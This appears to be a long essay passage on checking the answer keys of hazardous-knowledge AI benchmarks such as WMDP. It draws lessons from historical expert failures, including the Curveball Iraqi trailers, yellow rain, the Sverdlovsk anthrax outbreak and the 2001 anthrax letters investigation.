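WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the older public test mentioned in the previous section, uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, created it partly to test "unlearning", which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Its authors came from about 20 institutions, but they included nine of the 22 organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, so the two tests are not wholly separate cases.

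The later criticism of WMDP concerned the design of its questions. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper on removing dangerous material from training data, reported that models can answer many of the biology questions from surface cues, without the knowledge the questions are supposed to test.

A multiple-choice version of the yeast question shows how this can happen. Three of the options are "the pipette was dirty", "the yeast had died" and "the lamp was broken". The fourth is "above a certain density, the reading no longer rises in proportion to the number of cells, so the undiluted sample reads too low". Someone with no laboratory experience could guess the fourth because it is the longest and most careful. A hundred biologists from different institutions will rightly approve the answer key, but their agreement doesn't show that the question measures knowledge of biology.

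Shortcuts like this inflate scores. Suppose that 30 of 100 four-option questions give their answers away. A model with no knowledge of biology could get those 30 right and, on average, a quarter of the other 70 by guessing, for a score of 47.5 instead of the 25 expected from chance. A developer testing whether unlearning worked might then mistake the model's skill at spotting the likeliest option for dangerous knowledge.

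To limit guessing, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam required at least five options per multiple-choice question. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, they encouraged question writers to change the question, for instance by adding options. Models still did better on multiple-choice questions than on short-answer ones, though the difference could have causes other than guessing. Keeping only the questions that models fail helps remove guessable ones, but it also keeps questions whose answer keys are wrong, so a tester who uses this filter needs to check the answers more thoroughly afterwards.

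A tester can look for shortcuts by hiding the questions and asking a model to choose from the options alone. On four-option questions with well-shuffled answers, the model should be right about 25% of the time. A score well above that means the options contain clues to the answer. The developer of a withheld test can run this check on its own secure computers without showing any items to another virologist.

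## The Iraqi trailers: cleared experts who relied on one source

In October 2002, five months before the invasion, American intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They also said Iraq could make such weapons in mobile plants. After the invasion, investigators found neither the weapons nor the plants.

Two official inquiries examined how so many specialists came to agree on this. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 and restated its conclusions in *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in March 2005, and its *Case Study* of Iraq gives the fuller account of the source behind the claim.

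### One engineer, about a hundred reports

The story of the mobile plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials called Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed his claims to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports based on his account. He described seven mobile units, three of them already producing, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion. He also claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

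The Germans would not let Americans question Curveball, saying he would refuse to talk to them. Only one American met him before the war, in May 2000, to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. The American noticed that Curveball seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.

The DIA officials who handled the reports saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe the source. The analysts, at the CIA's weapons centre, WINPAC, could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. They decided it was, and the agencies called him "credible". The WMD Commission points out that a lay reader would have taken that word to mean someone had vetted him.

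### The sources that seemed to confirm him

In their October 2002 estimate, the agencies attributed their information about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three others, who had each supplied a single report. One was an asylum seeker who took back his claim a year later. Another came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA had warned other agencies in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

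Nearly all the reports therefore depended on one man's honesty. A hundred reports with perfectly correlated errors count as one report under the formula for the effective number of experts.

Some of the other confirmation was real but irrelevant to the claim. Satellite images showed buildings where Curveball said they were, which proved at most that he had been there. A CIA memorandum recorded that American contractors had replicated his design and that "it works". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg later pointed out that this cryptic remark left questions open. Even a perfect replica would have shown only that someone could build such a plant, not that Iraq had built one.

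Analysts explained away evidence that contradicted Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers used to enter and leave one site. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool the satellites, but the Iraq Survey Group later established that it was there by 1997. The analysts had some reason to suspect deception, because Iraq had hidden much of its weapons work before the 1991 Gulf War, but analysts who attribute every missing plant to concealment can't discover that the plants don't exist.

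### Doubts that did not travel

In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other good sources.

On 19 December a CIA operations officer and a WINPAC analyst argued about Curveball at a meeting. The officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that he had stopped providing information once he had the equivalent of a green card. The analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as "master of" the case and looked to her for answers. His written summary played down the officer's doubts. The analyst knew the reports best, but that did little to help her judge whether their source was lying.

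On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that no one had been able to verify the information. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations nine days later. The German officer who supervised the case was aghast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell of the doubts. The CIA's director and deputy director at the time both denied receiving a clear warning, but some of their subordinates remembered otherwise.

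### Two trailers, five inspections

In April 2003 Kurdish forces stopped a strange trailer near Mosul. Coalition forces received it on 19 April, according to *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility* (Rhem, 2003). American troops found a second one in early May at a research centre in Mosul, where looters had apparently stripped some of the equipment, according to the CIA's *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants*. Five groups of specialists inspected one or both trailers.

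| Inspectors | When | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical and biological intelligence support team | April 2003, first trailer only | Not given | Could support limited biological production, but chemical or industrial use also possible |
| Joint Task Force 20, a US and British military team | April 2003, first trailer only | Not given | Probably one of the reported weapons trailers |
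| CIA analysts | Mid-May 2003 | 3 | Agreed with the task force |
| US and British civilian experts, led by the DIA | 25–26 May 2003, both trailers | 9 | Could not make biological agents as configured, could make hydrogen |
| Iraq Survey Group | Reported September 2004, both trailers | Not given | Almost certainly built to make hydrogen |

The task force that inspected one of the trailers early on identified it as one of those "reported", so it was comparing what it saw with Curveball's description. Curveball then looked at photographs of the trailer and recognised some of the equipment. One of the three CIA analysts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had relied on the task force's analysis and on the similarity to Curveball's reports.

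The three teams' agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if they had worked independently, because at least two of their three favourable verdicts relied partly on Curveball, and one of those two also relied on the other. The support team, which looked first, was the most cautious.

On 7 May the Pentagon's intelligence chief, Stephen Cambone, publicly compared the trailer with Curveball's account. He said that experts saw no function for it beyond "what the defector said it was for", as The Washington Times (2003) reported. Initial tests had found no trace of a biological agent, and Cambone said that someone seemed to have washed the equipment with a caustic substance.

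The nine civilian scientists and engineers must have known what answer Washington expected, since it had been in the newspapers for more than two weeks. They examined both trailers and sent home a unanimous three-page report on 27 May. They concluded that the equipment could produce hydrogen, though with a serious risk of explosion, and that it could not work as a biological plant in its present form. One of them later said that their answer had been clear within the first four hours, according to CBS News' *Did White House Push Bogus WMD Claim?*.

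### "Agree with the experts"

The CIA and DIA published their paper on the trailers the next day. CIA analysts had finished the classified version on 16 May, before the nine arrived in Iraq. The agencies wrote in the public text, reproduced by USINFO (2003), that they "agree with the experts" that weapons production was the trailers' "only consistent, logical purpose". The CIA put the innocent explanation under the heading "Hydrogen Production Cover Story". Officials told reporters they were confident mainly because the trailers matched what Iraqi sources had said, according to Broad (2003). The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, objected that the agencies had found no biological agent and had reached their conclusion only by ruling out alternatives. On 29 May President Bush said, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction."

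A CIA scientist who had taken part in the inspection emailed the contents of the contrary report to his colleagues at the agency. On 6 June the CIA told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that it had considered the team's findings before publishing and had not changed its mind. It added that the team's sceptics "still have not been able to find a credible alternate use", although they had written in their summary that the system could make hydrogen.

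The team finished a 122-page report in June. The DIA did not formally send either document to other agencies, and posted the full report on an internal network only in 2004. The public learned of the mission from an April 2006 Washington Post story, which The Spokesman-Review also carried. The White House (2006) replied that investigators had only later found the official paper to be wrong. This doesn't excuse the agencies for claiming the agreement of "the experts" a day after nine experts had unanimously disagreed, though it may be a fair defence of the president, who had the agencies' published judgement to go on.

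In September 2004, the Iraq Survey Group found that the supposed fermentor lacked eleven features it would have needed to make a biological weapon, and that adding ten of them would have meant a major rebuild. The group had also interviewed more than sixty people with possible links to Curveball's story, and none gave evidence of a mobile weapons programme. Travel records showed that he was out of Iraq when the accident he described supposedly happened. The CIA had finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew his reports in May.

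The group's conclusion deserves more weight than another panel's opinion would. The group combined independent evidence from an engineering study, interviews and documents, and its head reported to the director of the CIA, whose claim it overturned.

### Which causes would affect a test key

Reviewers of an answer key could easily depend on a common source, as the analysts depended on Curveball. They might all rely on the same laboratory manual, review article or former supervisor. A manual's author is usually honest, unlike Curveball, but an honest mistake spreads in the same way. A tester can ask each reviewer where the answer comes from, and should treat two who name the same manual as little better than one. Asking the question's author to confirm a doubtful key adds little evidence, because the author is vouching for their own claim, as Curveball was when he recognized the photographs.

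The analysts also shared an expectation that Iraq still had weapons. The WMD Commission thought this suspicion reasonable, but found that it hardened until analysts wanted proof that Iraq had none. The Senate committee called this "group think" in 2004, according to The Vindicator's *Senate report*. A reviewer who sees the answer key before working out her own answer is in a similar position, because she starts by assuming that the key is right. A tester can prevent this by hiding the key until she has answered, whereas the CIA could not make its analysts forget Saddam Hussein's record.

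The CIA's reply to the nine experts suggests another precaution, which is to let reviewers reject an answer key without supplying a replacement. A reviewer may be able to see that an answer is impossible without knowing the right one, just as an engineer can see that a tank won't grow bacteria without knowing what it is for. If the review form requires a replacement, some keys that reviewers know are wrong will stay in the test.

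Restricted access to the raw reports did harm even among people with the necessary clearances. The Germans refused to give the CIA the original transcripts of their interviews with Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, and the CIA did not share its worries about his behaviour with analysts elsewhere. Test reviewers are better placed in one respect, since they can read the whole question and often answer it from their own experience. But if the answer comes from an unpublished experiment, they may never see the data. They may also never hear that an earlier reviewer objected.

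The evidence is weakest for *pressure on dissenters*, at least as a cause of the original mistake. The WMD Commission found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, and the analysts insisted they believed what they wrote. Some did say that managers at WINPAC rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus. The clearest cases of pressure came after the invasion. In late 2003 an analyst who argued that Curveball had invented his story was accused by his office director of "making waves". The analyst later had to leave WINPAC, as did a colleague who wanted to reassess the claims about chemical weapons. Their treatment helps explain why the CIA took so long to admit the error.

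The same could happen with a test. A developer who has already published scores and released a model has a reason not to welcome a reviewer who finds ten errors in the answer key, even if nobody pressured her during the original review. She has much less at stake than the CIA's analysts did, but she may still worry about losing the next contract.

### Why the nine were right

The nine experts' unanimity did not in itself make their conclusion more reliable, because those on the other side agreed with each other too. The task force and the CIA analysts had also examined the trailers in person, so inspection did not set the nine apart. Knowledge of germ weapons did not guarantee a correct judgment either. *U.S. Analysts Link Iraq Labs to Germ Arms* (Miller and Broad, 2003) quotes William Patrick, a former senior official in America's biological weapons programme, who had "no doubt" that the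 equipment was a simple plant for producing an organism like anthrax.

The nine had the engineering skill to work out what the equipment could do as it stood, while the earlier inspectors had relied on how closely it resembled a description. That comparison was only as reliable as the description, but the finding that the fermentor lacked parts did not depend on any belief about Iraq. The nine may have had other advantages, since they came later and saw both trailers, and the official accounts contain little about the skills of the first two teams. But the Iraq Survey Group's list of missing parts supports the same explanation, because it was also based on what a working fermentor needs.

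For a test question, the nearest equivalent is to carry out the procedure, which is easy with yeast. When the organism is too dangerous for that, the tester can look for reviewers who have done the work and ask them to go through the procedure step by step and predict the result. If they do this separately and without seeing the answer key, their agreement is better evidence that the answer is correct than the approval of reviewers who only recognise the answer they were taught.

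## Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk: trusted insiders against outside scientists

The experts on both sides of the dispute over the Iraqi trailers worked for governments. Two Cold War disputes set government specialists with access to secret information against university scientists without it. One was about "yellow rain", a substance that the United States called a Soviet poison, and the other was about an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson took part in both. His explanation of yellow rain has held up much better than the government's. On Sverdlovsk, however, American intelligence rightly suspected a leak from a military plant while he still found the Soviet denial plausible.

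### The charge of toxin warfare

On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal poisons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) traces the charge to refugees who had been describing chemical attacks since 1975. Many were Hmong, a people from the Laotian highlands whom the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces. They said aircraft had dropped coloured smoke, powder or liquid on their villages, most often a yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs and left sticky spots. They also reported vomiting, blisters and bleeding, and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos by the end of 1981.

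These symptoms matched no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in American military medical intelligence, noticed that they resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain. Trichothecene poisoning was a reasonable hypothesis, and laboratories could test it.

### Two laboratories find toxins and four do not

Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, found three trichothecenes on leaves and stems that supposedly came from a Cambodian battlefield. He found none on a control sample from outside the area. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, found three trichothecenes in a yellow powder that an ABC News team brought back from a refugee camp. He also found a synthetic compound in the powder, which suggested that it was manufactured. Both men found high levels of trichothecenes in tissue from a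 man who died after an alleged attack in Cambodia.

Four defence laboratories then looked for trichothecenes and found none. Most of the figures below come from *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008) by Meselson and Robinson, who had both argued against the charge since the 1980s.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | Plants, powders and about 80 blood and urine samples | In nearly 40% of the blood and urine, and in some of the rest |
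| Rutgers University | The ABC News powder and tissue from one dead man | In both |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 blood and urine samples | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |
| French defence research centre | Number not given | None |

Tucker gives a lower figure for the US Army, more than 80 samples, which may cover only its early tests. If each of Porton Down's 20 blood and urine samples had a 40% chance of containing detectable toxin, the rate found at Minnesota, the chance of all 20 testing negative would have been less than one in 10,000. This assumes that the samples were comparable and independent, and that the toxin had not decayed.

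The American and British defence laboratories mostly tested samples that Minnesota and Rutgers had not, so their negative results do not by themselves prove Mirocha and Rosen wrong. The clearest conflict concerns a yellow material that a plane had supposedly sprayed near Phu Bia, a Hmong stronghold in Laos, in March 1981. Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, more than in any other sample. The defence laboratories tested portions of the same material and found nothing, although their methods should have detected a few parts per million.

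Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. An investigator at the US Naval Research Laboratory found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week, which gave the defenders some support. But if the toxins disappear so quickly, Minnesota's own result is hard to explain, because the Phu Bia sample reached Mirocha's laboratory seven months after the alleged attack. The blood results are hard to explain for the same reason. Army researchers who injected monkeys with T-2 concluded that a blood test for its main breakdown product was useful for only six hours, but most refugees gave blood weeks after the events they described.

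Contamination could explain the positive results, though nobody has shown that it occurred. Minnesota's researchers had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years, and a trace left on equipment can spoil a test that measures parts per billion. The American and British defence laboratories had no such history, yet they still needed new glassware for every analysis.

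Published accounts of the control samples conflict. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal military report from 1987 in which 24 of 146 controls tested positive. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, a 2007 reanalysis of declassified documents, Katz and Singer write that all the controls were negative and that 26 of 146 alleged victims were positive. If both counts of positives are right, the toxins turned up in 16% of the controls and 18% of the alleged victims, and the test results don't link the toxins to attacks. Because both totals are 146, the same people may also appear as controls in one account and victims in the other.

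Sending part of a sample to a second laboratory is a good check on contamination and faulty instruments, because two laboratories are unlikely to have the same accident. It can't correct a fault that was already in the sample. Refugees had collected most of the yellow rain samples, and nobody kept a reliable record of who had handled them. A second laboratory also can't tell where a toxin came from. The agreement between Mirocha and Rosen about the dead man's tissue is evidence that he had trichothecenes in his body, but he could have eaten mouldy grain. Meselson thought he had, because the levels were highest in the stomach and intestines. The government's defenders replied that the man could have swallowed toxin he had first inhaled, which would also fit the chemistry.

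### From pollen to bees

American investigators had held samples since 1979, but nobody identified the yellow material until January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down put some under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Scientists in Australia, Thailand and Canada soon found the same thing independently.

American officials fitted the pollen into their existing theory. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson suggested that the pollen helped carry the toxin into the lungs and called the result "a very clever, clever mixture". After reading the transcript, Meselson began to investigate. In April 1983, he and a colleague from MIT brought together 35 government and university experts, including Rosen and a State Department official who had defended the charge. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, had found that the pollen came from plants common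 in Southeast Asia. She had also found that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf, whereas a weapon made in a Soviet factory should have been far more uniform.

A botanist at the meeting suggested telephoning Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. When Seeley heard the spots described, he concluded that they were bee droppings.

Later evidence supported him. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the contents, even in the ABC News sample in which Rosen had found toxins. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched wild honeybees near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high for people on the ground to see them easily. Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had reported similar showers in 1976 and had also called them yellow rain.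 Some had thought that aircraft were spraying poison, until scientists from Nanjing University traced the spots to bees.

Meselson proposed that refugees had connected these harmless showers with illnesses that had other causes, such as mouldy food, or smoke and tear gas from real attacks.

Government investigators also found some of the best evidence against the charge. From late 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments questioned refugees in Thailand more carefully than earlier interviewers had. One man who had claimed to have seen chemical attacks "with his own eyes" now admitted that others had told him about them. A resistance leader who had lived on Phu Bia for eight years had never experienced one. In 1985 the team cabled Washington that the information about yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government did not publish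 this, and critics learned of it only through freedom-of-information requests. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) pointed out that the administration was still accusing the Soviet Union in its 1987 report to Congress.

### The case that chemical weapons were used

Katz and Singer make the fullest case for the other side. They reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and concluded that the evidence strongly supports the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used, but is not definitive. They point out that more than 60% of refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 were consistent with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. Alleged victims in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan described similar symptoms, and bees are not known to produce such showers in Afghanistan. Some samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen, and bees cannot explain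 toxin in blood.

These arguments are weaker than they look. Many refugees came from places under attack, so their reports would match military records even if the attacks involved only ordinary bombs and smoke. The argument from toxins in samples depends on the disputed laboratory results. Tucker reports that Robert Gates, at his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director, admitted that the agency's allegation of chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false", though he did not elaborate. Katz and Singer distrust testimony from 1983 onwards because refugees by then knew that they could gain from being victims, but earlier interviewers had asked leading questions and let Hmong leaders choose the witnesses.

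Katz and Singer reached their conclusion by sorting the evidence into twelve blocks and scoring each for reliability and for how well it fitted each hypothesis. They first tried the method on cases with known solutions, including Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law & Order*. They acknowledge that the investigator's bias can affect the scores. Several blocks, including the Hmong interviews and the data on attacks, also appear to depend largely on what refugees said, so scoring them separately can count one mistake several times, much as the CIA did with Curveball's reports.

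Hillmer and Yang (2017), in *Ignorance as Bias*, say they are agnostic about yellow rain but object to treating the bee explanation as proven. They criticise a 2012 episode of the radio programme *Radiolab*, whose presenters challenged Eng Yang, a Hmong man who described himself as a survivor. The presenters left untranslated his remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders should not assume that villagers can't recognise local insects. However, Meselson and Robinson report that when investigators showed bee droppings to refugees who claimed to have witnessed attacks, several identified the droppings as the poison.

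Someone may have used another chemical. Tucker suggests an unidentified incapacitating agent, because a 1969 American military memorandum describes four incidents in which communist forces in Vietnam seem to have used one. Meselson and Robinson accept only that riot-control agent was present. Nobody has recovered a shell or rocket contaminated with toxin. Kenneth Alibek, a defector who had been a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, doubted that the Soviet Union could have produced the toxins in quantity without his knowledge, though he did not know about every part of the programme. The evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings is very strong, and the evidence for toxin weapons is poor, but it is hard to prove that no chemical attack of any kind took place.

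### Why tainted meat seemed plausible

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that usually affects grazing animals. American agencies suspected that a military microbiology plant in the city had accidentally released spores into the air. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat or handled sick animals. If the Americans were right, the plant's work might have violated the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

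Meselson had asked for years to take independent scientists to the city. In 1986 he was invited to Moscow instead, where he met four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who heard the doctors found their account plausible but wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infection.

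There were good reasons to take the doctors seriously. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city did die of it that spring. The timing also seemed to fit contaminated meat better than inhaled spores. New cases appeared over nearly six weeks, but people who inhaled spores were usually thought to fall ill within two to six days, an estimate based on very little data. On that estimate, a single cloud of spores should have caused a short outbreak, while a family might eat contaminated meat weeks after its neighbours did.

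The doctors' account was consistent and medically possible, but Curveball's false description of his trailers was also consistent and plausible. The Americans who heard the doctors in 1988 could not check where the patients had been or what their lungs looked like.

### Sixty-six deaths and a north wind

Meselson's team finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The team included the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, a veterinary scientist, and Olga Yampolskaya, a Russian doctor who had treated the victims. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. Russian pathologists still had notes from 42 autopsies, and in 1993 they published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

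A government list used to compensate families named 68 people who had died. The team removed three because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man from the autopsy notes, for a total of 66 deaths. It also identified 11 survivors.

Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and survivors to find out where the patients had been in early April. The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked. This group included survivors, so it is not the same as the 66 people who died. When the team mapped the patients' probable daytime locations, 57 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, which brought the total to 60.

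The exceptions helped to date the release. Nine of the 66 patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the southern part of the city, where most of the others did. Five of them had attended army reservist classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base next to the plant. Airport weather records showed a northerly wind blowing along the strip for most of that day. Fewer than 2% of the reports from the rest of April showed wind from that direction. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April.

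Animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the plant. In the Soviet account, these animals were the source of the human cases. But the earliest animal deaths the team could confirm as anthrax occurred on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human illness. Contaminated meat might have caused clusters of cases around a farm or a market, but it would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

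The long outbreak turned out to be compatible with a single release. In monkey experiments, spores had survived in the lungs for many weeks, and some animals had fallen ill only after about 90 days. The longest such delay among the people who died in Sverdlovsk was 43 days.

The team could not explain why none of the patients was younger than 24, or establish what the plant had been doing. Alibek later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account would explain the release, but the evidence that a release happened does not depend on it.

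### Who had the missing evidence

American officials had classified information in both disputes, and Meselson was independent of them in both. The officials were still wrong about yellow rain, and Meselson at first gave the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk too much credit. Insiders also provided useful evidence. A British government scientist discovered the pollen, and Russian pathologists had kept the autopsy notes.

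Another toxicologist on Watson's team would probably have compared the same symptoms with the same list of poisons. Nowicke and Seeley contributed more because they knew about pollen and bees and could suggest what else the yellow spots might be. At Sverdlovsk, a third Soviet doctor repeating the story about meat would have added little. The autopsies, the map and the weather records could each have contradicted the leak theory, but all supported it.

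An optical engineer might likewise help more with the yeast question than another biologist would. Her explanation would still be only a guess until someone tested it, as Seeley's was until people found hollow pollen grains and watched the bees.

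## The anthrax letters and the bird flu papers: reviewers with a stake

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI needed advice from the few scientists who knew the bacterium well, but any of them might also have had the means to commit the crime.

Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland, was one of the FBI's advisers. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) credits him with an "integral role" in the early investigation and also names him as the only person behind the letters. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors sought an indictment, so no court has tested the allegation.

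### The adviser and his flask

In January 2002 Ivins gave agents sketches and photographs as evidence that the bacteria in the letters looked like a former colleague's stocks and not his own. If Ivins sent the letters, as the Department of Justice concluded, he was trying to mislead the investigation. If he was innocent, he was mistaken about his own stocks, since later tests found the letters' unusual variants in one of his flasks. An honest expert might have made this mistake, because the variants were easy to miss in ordinary laboratory work.

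The flask, labelled RMR-1029, became central to the case. A technician had noticed that a few colonies grown from the letters differed from the rest in texture and colour. Scientists traced the differences to mutations and spent several years developing genetic tests for four of them. In 2002, before the tests were ready, the FBI began collecting samples of the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters, from every laboratory known to hold it. Only eight of the 1,059 usable samples tested positive for all four mutations, and investigators concluded from laboratory records that all eight came from RMR-1029.

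The Department of Justice also relied on non-genetic evidence. Ivins spent more than 31 evening and weekend hours in his secure laboratory in September 2001, compared with fewer than nine in the first seven months of the year. He said he went there to get away from a difficult home life. Investigators found no experiment to explain the hours, and they say they ruled out everyone else with access to the flask. The circumstantial case may be strong, but the defence never had a chance to answer it in court.

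In the first four months of the investigation, eight people had pointed the FBI to a different suspect, the former USAMRIID researcher Steven Hatfill. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. The eight may have known the same few facts about him, such as his habit of warning colleagues about anthrax attacks. If so, their agreement added little to what one of them could have told the FBI.

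### A mistake that experts shared

In October 2001 Ivins wrote to a co-worker that he had read that the Ames strain was very common in laboratories across the country. Although this claim would have helped a guilty man, because a strain that everyone had would be hard to trace, at least two of his colleagues also believed it. A microbiologist whom the Department of Justice calls arguably the foremost expert on the genetics of anthrax still believed it in May 2008.

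They were all wrong. The FBI compiled its own list from transfer records, the inventories of more than 100 laboratories, interviews and scientific papers, and found the strain in only 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones. An interviewer who asked four of these specialists would have heard the same wrong answer four times, though most of them had no apparent reason to lie. The records were better evidence because they documented individual shipments and stocks and did not depend on what anthrax researchers generally assumed.

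### What the FBI did to protect itself

The FBI did not know at first which advisers had something to hide. Recusal rules like those for AI evaluators would have been of limited use, because they depend on knowing who has a conflict of interest. The FBI could at least avoid depending on any one adviser. It convened three panels with 33 specialists in microbiology, chemistry, microscopy and the old American weapons programme to plan the analysis, and 29 laboratories helped carry it out.

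It also arranged for a second laboratory to keep a copy of each sample. In February 2002 Ivins and his technician submitted duplicate samples of four stocks. The FBI's repository rejected them because they were in the wrong kind of tube, and a laboratory at USAMRIID destroyed its set. Ivins submitted new samples in April. The sample that was supposed to come from RMR-1029 contained none of the four mutations.

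The duplicates from February had gone to Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University. In late 2006 the FBI learned that he still had them, and the sample Ivins had labelled RMR-1029 contained all four mutations. The FBI could test the flask itself, which it had seized in 2004, but only Keim's copy showed that Ivins had submitted a matching sample before he submitted one that did not match.

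Ivins suggested that a technician might have prepared the April sample, or that he had not received the instructions and had used his normal method, which could have missed the variants. The Department of Justice answers that both technicians denied preparing it, and that an agent's notes record Ivins's supervisor explaining the correct method at a meeting Ivins attended less than two weeks earlier.

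To find out whether the sample could have missed the mutations by chance, the FBI had scientists sample RMR-1029 another 30 times according to the instructions. Every sample contained at least three of the four mutations. That makes an accident unlikely for someone who followed the instructions, although 30 samples can't exclude it. Even if one sample in eleven missed two or more mutations, a set of 30 would include no such sample about 6% of the time. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a sample that someone took in a different way.

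The FBI also used polygraphs, and Ivins passed his in 2002. After investigators learned about medication he had been taking, two examiners separately reassessed the results, and both concluded that he had used tricks to pass. Their agreement would be more convincing if they had judged his chart among several others without knowing whose it was.

### What outside reviewers made of the science

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review its scientific work on the case. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but the link was "not as conclusive as stated" by the Department of Justice. The same mutations might have arisen separately in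 another culture. The committee also found the genetic evidence about Ivins's disputed sample weaker than the Department had claimed.

The committee also disagreed with the Department about the sender's skill. The Department had inferred from the quality of the spores that the sender was highly skilled, and Ivins himself had told investigators that the powder looked like professional work. The committee could reach no significant conclusion about the sender's skill, and it estimated that making the powder could have taken from two or three days to several months.

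The committee depended on the FBI for its material. It received about 9,000 pages at the start and another 641 at the end, when it first learned of tests on samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Those tests had found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA but no bacteria that would grow. The committee wanted a more thorough review of the tests, including the classified documents. It took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

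The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked more closely at the tests and how the samples were collected. According to GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), the genetic tests generally met the FBI's requirements, but the FBI had too little control over which samples were tested. Laboratories chose what to submit and interpreted the instructions differently. At one laboratory, the principal investigator chose the samples because nobody else working with the stocks would have understood what was in them.

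The FBI later searched three laboratories and found hundreds of stocks that the laboratories had not submitted, which made up 29% of the final collection. At one laboratory, the search produced 68 of the 71 samples. The laboratories also had to send their samples to USAMRIID, Ivins's own institute, for preparation and entry into the repository. FBI officials told GAO that they had thoroughly investigated every laboratory that submitted samples. That answers part of the criticism, but investigating the staff doesn't show that the collection was complete.

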